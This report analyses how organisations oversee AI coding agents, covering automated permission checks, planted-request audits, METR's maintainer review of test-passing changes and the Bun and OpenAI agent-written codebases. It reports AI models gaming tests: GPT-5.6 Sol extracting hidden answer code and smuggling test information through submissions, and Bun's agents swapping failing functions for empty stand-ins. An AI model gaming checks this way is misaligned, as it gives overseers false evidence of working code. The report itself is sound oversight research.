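The 17 per cent is the most important of these rates for an owner and also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of the 52 or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any harm that nobody noticed.

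The error rates reflect a choice about which errors matter more. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions but missed only 6.6 per cent of the 52 harmful ones. Adding the second pass almost eliminated the wrongful blocks but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

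Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### An example with 1,000 requests

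Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a week, and ten are harmful. One developer clicks through them and stops one of the ten, but also refuses 29 harmless requests because she wants the work done differently. A careful developer stops nine harmful requests and refuses 21 harmless ones. An automated check with error rates close to Anthropic's stops eight harmful requests and blocks four harmless ones.

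| Who decides | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive person | 1 | 9 | 29 | 97.0% |
| Careful person | 9 | 1 | 21 | 97.0% |
| Automated check | 8 | 2 | 4 | 98.8% |

The two developers have the same approval rate, but the inattentive one lets through nine times as many harmful requests. The automated check approves more than either developer and is still far safer than the inattentive one.

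The careful developer does slightly better than the check, but at 30 seconds a request, approvals take her more than eight hours. Reviewing only the 12 requests that the check blocked would take six minutes, and she could release the four harmless ones. But she would never see the two harmful requests that the check allowed. If either could destroy the company's main database, the owner should remove the agent's access to that database, because a low average error rate would not make up for losing it.

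If harmful requests were rarer, say one in 1,000 instead of ten in 1,000, most of the blocks would be mistakes, as with sepsis alerts. The developer might then start releasing blocked requests out of habit.

### Using planted cases to judge the agent and the approver

An owner can find out which kind of developer they have by planting harmful requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did. The share of planted requests the developer refuses is an estimate of the share of real harmful requests they stop. Dividing the number of real harmful requests they refused by that share gives a rough estimate of how many the agent made.

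Suppose the owner plants 20 harmful requests in the week's work:

| Planted requests refused | Real harmful requests refused | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0 | The agent probably made few harmful requests |
| 18 of 20 | 9 | It made about 10, and about 1 got through |
| 2 of 20 | 1 | It made about 10, and about 9 got through |
| 2 of 20 | 0 | The reviewer's record says little about the agent |

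Without planted requests, an owner would probably conclude that the reviewer who refused only one real request had a better agent than the reviewer who refused nine. The estimate of ten is much less reliable when it is based on a single refusal, so an owner with an inattentive reviewer should have someone examine a sample of approved actions without time pressure.

The planted requests have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are all obvious, the test will overstate the reviewer's ability. Whether to refuse them also shouldn't be a matter of opinion. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. People may disagree less than these simulated reviewers, but an owner should still agree with the team beforehand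 on which actions anyone ought to refuse.

Planted requests take up review time, and if they come too often, reviewers will start to look for them and be more alert than usual. Planting a few each month and adding up the results over a quarter would reduce both problems. The software must also prevent a planted action from running if someone approves it.

### When the supplier grades its own check

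Anthropic built the check, chose most of the tests and published the results, and it benefits commercially if customers trust those results. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes. However, a company concerned only with promotion would be unlikely to have published the 17 per cent miss rate.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test the check with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement wasn't limited to cases Anthropic had seen, but these results also come from Anthropic's own account. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some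 overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous. An owner can depend less on the supplier by running planted requests through the check on a copy of the company's systems, and repeating this whenever the supplier updates the check.

A good score doesn't transfer responsibility. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the check may allow some risky actions, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At a minimum, the owner needs a record of what the agent did, but only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

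The owner should also choose the mode deliberately. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and a later version made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Administrators can set another default or disable auto mode. If a company has never chosen a setting, a software update could replace human approval with an automated check without the owner deciding to do so.

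### Do people pay more attention to fewer prompts?

Defenders of the change can argue that a distracted person's approval was never worth much, and that people who are asked less often may read the requests. Turan's simulation shows how asking less often could help, assuming a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. If the system sends every action to that reviewer, 57 per cent of dangerous actions get through. If it sends only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of dangerous ones get through, even though some never reach the reviewer. But Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and calls for a study that measures how real reviewers tire.

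The closest experiment with people does not support the reply. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group got an approval prompt for every action. Another got prompts only for the ten actions that an automated check flagged, including all seven that overstepped. The group with 18 prompts approved 40.3 per cent of the overstepping actions, and the group with ten approved 46.1 per cent.

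Yan didn't design the experiment to answer this question. The session took about 11 minutes, probably too little time for anyone to tire, and the difference between the two groups was small. Anthropic's test measured how refusals fell as prompts accumulated, but it didn't compare people who got many prompts with people who got few. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. A company with several hundred developers could find out by randomly giving half of them fewer prompts for a few months, planting the same harmful requests in both groups and comparing how many each group refused.

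## When passing tests stops being good evidence

Refusing a dangerous command doesn't show whether the agents' finished work is right. An owner who receives hundreds of changes or reports a week can't read them all, so they usually see evidence about the work instead. That evidence can get worse without any change in the figures the owner sees.

| What the owner sees | What it can show | How it can mislead |
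|---|---|---|
| Test results | The work does what the tests require | The tests leave something out, or the agent got round them |
| The agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | It omits a failed step or a weak assumption |
| Logs | Which actions the agent took | They rarely show whether an action was sensible |
| AI reviews | Faults that another model can recognise | The reviewer has the same blind spots as the author |

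Logs sometimes include the reasoning a model writes as it works, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Test results seem to be the strongest evidence of the four because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, and some software teams now rely mainly on them.

### How maintainers judged changes that had passed

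METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how reliably passing tests indicates an acceptable fix. It used a well-known benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). An AI agent writes a fix for each problem, and software tests it. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept the fixes.

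Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results use the 265 changes that had passed the tests. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

The maintainers knew some changes came from people, but METR didn't tell them which. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer could remember an old change to the project. They worked on GitHub as usual, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR told them the changes had passed tests.

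The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR treated this as the highest achievable rate for good changes and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 per cent.

METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after this adjustment. Its averages imply a slightly lower figure of 42 per cent. Maintainers accepted about 39 of every 100 AI changes that had passed, and dividing by 0.68 raises that to 58. The 68 per cent is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the share that fell short between about a quarter and a half.

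Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and others were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. An owner should treat these reasons differently, because poor style slows later work, whereas a change that passes its tests without fixing the problem shows that the tests were misleading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its changes passed without working properly. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

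Maintainers' fussiness about details doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. When METR repeated the analysis and counted any change more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

The agents had only one attempt each, though, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Newer models may also do better. METR found signs that the gap was widening by 9.6 percentage points a year, but it considers this weak evidence, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only the leading models.

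Tests can also reject good work. METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), however, cites an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of 138 problems. OpenAI had picked problems that a leading model often failed, so bad tests were probably more common among them than in the benchmark as a whole. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Few companies have checked their own tests this closely.

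### A score that depends on how cheating counts

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed information about the secret tests.

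| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. An owner whose dashboard counts only passes is using the method that makes the agent look best, because software that checks the final result records cheating as success if the result passes. METR's usual method requires somebody to examine how the agent reached its result, and even then the count includes only the cheating they detect.

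METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on this kind of evaluation as formal oversight. An owner who receives an outside assessment of a supplier's model should find out whether the supplier could have blocked the assessment.

### Agents that followed the evidence but judged it badly

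Agents can produce bad work without cheating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model access for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

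The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. An owner who checked only that the code ran and the numbers matched would have found little wrong, but the original authors objected to hand-picked data and to conclusions far broader than the experiments could support.

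AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, without rethinking the experiments. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An owner who relies on an agent's summary should therefore ask for all the reviews.

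This evidence comes from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Whether work passes AI review can depend on which AI reviews it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents each reviewed 117 agent-written papers. The strictest and most lenient agents' scores differed by 2.8 points on average, and these differences mattered more than any tendency to favour their own work.

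### When agents review code they wrote

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, suggests that AI agents commonly review their own code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports that 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to do this. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code.

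In the same survey, 82 per cent said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47 per cent figure doesn't mean that nobody else looked at the code. When asked who is accountable if one agent writes a change, another reviews it and software merges it, 48 per cent chose the person who requested the change and 14 per cent chose the person who approved it. Either person could be held accountable for a system they have no power to restrict.

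Self-review is less reliable in the same conversation as the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for SWE-bench problems and then rated them. When a model rated its fix in a new conversation, it had a 99 per cent chance of scoring a correct fix above an incorrect one. When it gave the rating in the same response as the fix, the chance fell to 89 per cent, mainly because it rated incorrect fixes more generously. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself.

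Starting each review in a new conversation is therefore an easy improvement. But Khullar and colleagues ran tests to decide which fixes were correct, so their experiment can't show whether a review in a new conversation would catch the faults METR's maintainers found. A new conversation also doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the code.

### Why a second check may add little

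Suppose agents make 1,000 faulty changes and each of two checks misses 100 of them, or 10 per cent. If the checks' mistakes are independent, 10 faults get past both, or 1 per cent. But if the second check misses 60 of the 100 faults that the first one missed, 6 per cent get past both. The second check's overall miss rate is 10 per cent in either case, so testing it separately would not reveal the difference.

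The general rule is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

The 60 per cent in this example is realistic for leading models, at least on one task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each have an 8 per cent error rate and their errors are correlated to that degree, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time.

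Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that they provide as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Their main group had ten judges, built from five smaller models, and a correlation of 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth only 1.4.

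Buying the second model from another company may not help either. In the same study, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's models did with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Changing the type of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI judge.

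None of these studies measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same bug. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) described how reviewers behaved in real reviews of AI-written code, but didn't judge whether they were right. It proposes planting known faults and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author with reviewers that don't. An owner who has AI review AI-written code, as Meta does with RADAR, could run that test privately. The most useful number would be the share of faults missed by the first check that the second also missed.

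### Human reviewers disagree and miss errors too

Someone who prefers automated checks can reply that people are a poor standard. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

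People also miss faults. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the planted commands. In the LeadDev survey, only 26 per cent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 11 per cent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI code is so polished that reviewers become less careful.

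The reply is right that one maintainer's rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. An owner shouldn't withdraw an agent because of it. But the reply doesn't explain METR's overall result, because the same maintainers were less likely to accept AI changes than human ones. Their disagreements also seem to have been mostly about finishing touches, since they rated the average human change as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable.

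An inaccurate reviewer can still be valuable if they make different mistakes from the earlier checks. In the example with 1,000 faulty changes, the first check missed 100. A person who misses half of all faults, independently of that check, would let 50 of those 100 through, while the AI check would let 60 through even though it misses only 10 per cent of faults overall. The person's advantage shrinks if polished code misleads them and the AI in the same way, so the owner has to measure that advantage.

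Independence doesn't always matter more than accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group's majority vote improved from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent correct, but the vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone was 93.3 per cent correct.

### Tests the agent did not write

The simplest way to make tests more independent is to have someone other than the agent write them and to prevent the agent from reading or changing them. Asking the agent for more tests is a poor substitute. Bhati describes research by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often for problems they failed as for those they solved. Many of these tests only displayed what the code did without checking it against a required result.

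The owner also needs to know whether the tests can detect faults. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) used hidden tests and mutation checks, neither of which needs an AI judge. In a mutation check, software introduces small faults into the code and runs the tests again. If it changes "greater than" to "less than" in a payment limit and every test still passes, the tests don't check that limit properly.

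Hidden tests would have made some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating harder if they had stayed hidden. They wouldn't have closed the gap METR found between test results and maintainers' judgments. The agents in that study hadn't written the tests either, and tests catch only the problems their authors thought to check for.

### Outcome checks after release

Results in use are more independent evidence, because they don't depend on what a reviewer expected to go wrong. A retailer can release a change to 1 per cent of customers, compare their rate of failed payments with everyone else's, and undo the change if theirs is higher. It can also record which faults reach customers and trace them to the agent and the checks that let them through.

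Few companies seem to check outcomes consistently. In the LeadDev survey, 22 per cent of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, while 30 per cent said theirs tracked how much AI processing they used. Outcome checks come too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending customers' records to the wrong company, and they can miss a security hole for months. They work best for frequent, reversible work with a clear measure of failure.

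### Random deep audits

A deep audit is a full review of finished work by someone competent who has enough time. The auditor starts from the original request, reads the work and the logs, and decides whether the result is right before seeing the agent's summary or the AI reviewer's conclusion. The owner should choose the items at random from everything that passed, including work that no person reviewed. If staff choose them, or agents can tell which items will be audited, the sample may look better than the rest.

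The owner can then compare the audits with the usual evidence. If 98 per cent of changes pass their tests and auditors approve 95 per cent of those, a pass is fairly good evidence. If the auditors' approval rate then falls to 80 per cent while the pass rate stays at 98 per cent, a pass has become weaker evidence, even though the dashboard hasn't changed.

Small audits can't show that serious faults are rare. If 30 random audits find none, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent. After 100 clean audits it could be 3 per cent, and after 300 it could be 1 per cent. These figures assume that auditors find every serious fault. An owner can check the auditors by adapting METR's method. Mixing in older human-written work that has held up well shows how often auditors reject good work, and adding known faults shows how many they miss.

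Audits don't need to take much reviewer time. At the software company with 500 reviewer hours a week, 50 audits a month at two hours each would use about 5 per cent of that time. The company can also use the results to find which faults the AI checks tend to miss together. Hossain and colleagues' methods for identifying shared errors need about 100 trusted examples, which these audits would supply in two months.

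### Narrower eligibility until the evidence recovers

When audits show that work that passes the tests is often wrong, the owner should narrow the range of tasks that agents may complete without a person until better tests are built, which may take weeks. The owner should start with tasks where the audits found faults and where mistakes are hardest to undo. Sending all of that work to reviewers would overload them, so the agents may have to do less of it for a while.

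The owner can decide in advance when to withdraw the agents' permission to complete a type of change alone. Suppose the company normally finds serious faults in 2 per cent of these changes, and the owner will withdraw permission if 50 random audits find four or more with serious faults. At the normal rate, the audits would reach that threshold by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If the rate rose to 15 per cent, they would reach it about 95 per cent of the time.

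The software company should also set a condition for restoring an agent's permission, or deadline pressure will determine when it is restored. CodeRabbit has such a condition for its own engineers, who can release most low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive told Kerner that CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who skip review on risky changes lose permission to release without it, and a person checks their work until their record improves. For agents, the software company could require 50 new audits with no more than one serious fault. Agents that were still wrong 15 per cent of the time would pass about 3 times in 1,000, while agents back at 2 per cent would pass about three quarters of the time.

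## Software teams that stopped reading every line

Narrowing eligibility gives reviewers less to check without changing their job, but two software projects changed the job itself. At OpenAI, a small team built a product without writing any code by hand, and didn't have to read the code the agents wrote. Anthropic bought Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025. One engineer at Bun supervised agents that moved its whole codebase to another programming language in 11 days. Both accounts come from engineers whose employers sell the agents, so their descriptions of the work are more reliable than their judgments of how well it went.

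### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product his team started from scratch in late August 2025. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests, the documentation and the tools that release new versions. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. In five months they merged about 1,500 changes, and the codebase reached about a million lines. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product, and some outsiders are testing an early version.

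Lopopolo puts the output at 3.5 changes per engineer per day. That roughly fits three engineers over a seven-day week, but the figure would be closer to five if only working days were counted. A million lines over 1,500 changes is about 670 lines per change, not counting code that the agents later replaced. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need almost six hours a day to read 3.5 such changes.

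As output grew, it became limited by the time people had to test the product. Lopopolo doesn't say how much output it took to reach that limit. The team responded by letting Codex do more of the testing. Each change gets its own running copy of the product, with its own logs and performance measurements. Codex can reproduce a bug there, record a video of it, write a fix and record a second video of the result. It often works on one task for more than six hours, sometimes while the engineers sleep.

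Codex also reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews and revises until they approve. Human review is optional, and Codex often merges its own work. Lopopolo defends having few checks before merging by arguing that agents produce far more than people can attend to, so correcting errors takes little effort while waiting holds up a lot of work. He concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. But high output makes errors easy to correct only if someone can undo them, as with a broken button in an internal tool.

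### What the engineers did instead

The engineers decided what to build next, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes. When Codex struggled, they looked for what was missing, such as a tool or documentation, and had Codex add it. They also relied heavily on linters, programs that check code against fixed rules. For example, code in each part of the product sits in a fixed set of layers and may depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter rejects code that breaks these rules, and its error message includes instructions for fixing it.

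Rules like this take very little human time per change. If an engineer spends four hours on a rule and software applies it to 1,500 changes, that is about ten seconds per change. The rule also works as well on the last change as on the first, but it only catches faults that somebody thought to describe.

Codex copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones, so poor code accumulated. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". Because this didn't scale, they wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared code instead of near-duplicates and never guessing the format of incoming data. Agents now regularly search for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product and propose repairs. A person can review most of the repairs in under a minute.

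An owner should be a little wary of that minute. It may be enough for a small repair, but a routine approval takes about as long. The agents wrote the code and the tests and now help grade the quality, so one blind spot could affect all three. Lopopolo gives no defect rate and doesn't say how much poor code remained before or after the change. The engineers' own checks and users' bug reports provide more independent evidence.

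### How one engineer supervised the Bun port

Before Bun was ported from the programming language Zig to Rust, it had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes had caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

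Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

He ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The reviewing agents saw the change but not its author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them found code that released memory while another component was still using it, a fault the compiler had not caught.

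The agents still needed supervision. Within the first two minutes of the main run, some were using commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he later asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Each time, he corrected the instructions for all the agents instead of repairing individual files by hand.

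Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026. It added just over a million lines, which would take about 2,500 hours to read at 400 lines an hour, far more than the 264 hours in 11 days. He read a lot of the old and new code side by side, and he also checked that the reviewers caught differences between the two versions and enforced the guide. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

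### What Bun's tests established and what they missed

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests work on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The Rust version passed the full suite on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. This is unusually strong evidence that the port is acceptable, because the suite existed before the port and the aim was to keep Bun's behavior the same.

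By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and then broke. The team had fixed all of them. He explains four in detail:

| What changed in the translation | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Rust removed a check from release builds, along with a step inside it | Live reloading failed in some React projects |
| The new code rejected an odd number of bytes, where the old code ignored the last one | Reading some text crashed the program |
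| A temporary limit on stored file names stayed in place | Large projects exceeded 270,272 names, where the old limit was 8.4 million |
| Bun handled colour codes after inserting a package name instead of before | A stray letter appeared after the name |

The live-reloading code still worked in the debug builds programmers use during development, so testing one of those would not have found the fault. The file-name limit is more worrying, because a comment in the code described the number as a placeholder until a later phase. Neither the reviewing agents nor the tests stopped it, though a simple text search for such comments might have found it.

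Bun 1.4, the first general release of the port, also brought many new features and fixed more than 2,900 issues. The notes for the next release, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), label at least 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. In one, requests with a short timeout ended too early, and in another, a command to delete a folder and its contents failed. The notes don't separate faults in the port from faults in the new features, so the number of known faults caused by the port could be anywhere from 19, if it caused none of the 15, to at least 34, if it caused them all.

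Sumner also counts 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version and are gone from 1.4.0. Comparing 128 with 19 or 34 is a poor way to judge the port, since a miscoloured help message counts as much as a crash. Prisma, which runs its cloud service on Bun, provides better evidence. It ran the same test of a known memory leak on both versions. The Zig version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions.

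Sumner says that Claude Code has used the port since 17 June and that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found in his own installation a Bun version number that was not yet public, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the port. The lack of complaints is encouraging, but any one program uses only part of Bun.

### The new division of work

The two projects moved people into similar jobs:

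| Job | OpenAI's product | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | Choose priorities and write acceptance criteria | Keep the same design and behaviour |
| Choose boundaries | Fix the layers and the permitted dependencies | Ban disruptive commands and cap memory use |
| Design checks | Write rules for linters and let agents run the product | Use the existing tests and separate AI reviewers |
| Sample results | Try the product and review some changes | Compare old and new code, and check the reviewers |
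| Handle exceptions | Decide what agents escalate, and supply what they lack | Change the workflow when agents take shortcuts |

OpenAI and Bun are the clearest examples of role redesign among the cases. Meta exempted low-risk changes but people still read the rest, whereas at OpenAI and Bun the engineers' main job was to look after the process that produced and checked the code. That process also became the most important thing to review. A mistake in Sumner's guide could have reached hundreds of files, so the hours he spent on it and the three-file trial were probably among the most valuable checks in the project.

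Other teams have moved partway in this direction. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Willison notes that the agent Claude Tag lands 65 per cent of that team's product engineering changes. As merges at Anthropic grew more than tenfold, the system that stores and combines code changes became the company's biggest development bottleneck, and the company replaced it with one of its own in five months. Faster merging doesn't give anyone more time to understand the changes.

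### The case for moving people away from the code

Reading every line was never as good a safeguard as it sounds, because people often approve things without checking them. An hour spent writing a rule that checks every later change may well prevent more faults than an hour spent on one more careful review. People also rely on a lot of code they have never read, including compilers and shared libraries, because they trust the checks on it and can see how it behaves.

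Sumner says his team would never have stopped other work for a year to do the port by hand, and would instead have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. If so, the fair comparison is with the old Zig code and its crashes, and Prisma's result favours the port.

Developers who step back from the code can still explain it. In his published account, Sumner traces several failures to particular lines and explains why Zig and Rust treat them differently. He could do this partly because he had asked for a close translation, so anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust version.

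### Lost understanding and fewer trained reviewers

OpenAI's product has no original human-written version to return to. Its engineers chose the structure and the rules, but nobody learned the details by writing the code. Lopopolo admits that his team doesn't know how well the design of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years. The project had run for five months, which is too short to show this, and the people who set its rules were still there to remember why they chose them.

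An owner has to explain what broke and why the checks allowed it. Agents can help with both, but if the model that wrote the code also explains the failure, someone has to be able to test that explanation, for example by reproducing the fault and predicting what a particular change will do. Otherwise, the owner can only repeat the agent's account and lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

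The agents may also be unavailable when the owner needs them. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable, the model used for the port, was temporarily unavailable because of US export controls. A team that depends on one supplier's model to repair its software should have another way to make repairs.

Engineers mostly learn to review code by writing and reviewing it, so a team that stops doing both will gradually run out of capable reviewers. Suppose ten engineers know a system well enough to judge a difficult change, and 15 per cent of them leave each year. If nobody new reaches that standard, between four and five remain after five years. Review capacity has fallen by more than half, even if the company employs as many engineers as before. The loss would be hard to see because the agents would keep producing changes at the same rate.

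In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), who leads engineering and product for Claude Code at Anthropic, names review, ownership and hiring as the bottlenecks that changed at the company. Hiring is on that list because teams working this way most need engineers who can tell when a plausible design is wrong, and those engineers have usually spent years doing the work that this arrangement removes.

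### What anyone has measured

Neither Lopopolo nor Sumner measured how well the engineers understood the code afterwards or whether their skills declined. The LeadDev survey asked engineers how confident they were that they understood AI-generated changes, and the records of the company that doubled its output show how often reviewers commented, but neither is a test of whether anyone could explain the code.

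According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the software company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and by June 2026 at least 82.6 per cent of its new code came from AI. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so the risk per change stayed about the same, but the company had more failures to explain, which adds to the owner's workload. If its engineers also understood less of each change, every explanation would take longer.

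An owner could measure engineers' understanding directly. Every few months, engineers could try to find the cause of a past failure they hadn't worked on, using the logs and code but no agent. The owner would record how many succeeded and how long they took. Rising times on faults of similar difficulty would suggest that understanding was declining. Comparing recent recruits with longer-serving staff would show whether the team was training replacements. If not, the owner could reserve some changes for people to write and review by hand, and accept that this work will be slower.

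### Why the results may not transfer

Both projects had expert staff who could change the agents' instructions as soon as they saw a problem. Sumner had built Bun and had once ported part of another program into Zig by hand, so he recognised bad translations. OpenAI's engineers designed their codebase around Codex from the start. A manager who inherits a payments system from a supplier has neither this expertise nor this control.

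Mistakes were also fairly easy to contain. OpenAI's product served its own staff and a few testers. Sumner treated merging and releasing as separate decisions, and users could stay on the last Zig version while others tried the new one. Going back gets harder once new fixes exist only in the Rust code, so before starting a port like this, an owner should decide how long to keep the old version working.

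Both projects had strong automatic checks, but only Bun's tests existed before the agents started work. A company with few tests could ask agents to write them first, but the agents might write tests that treat existing bugs as correct behaviour. Someone who knows what the system should do would have to check those tests.

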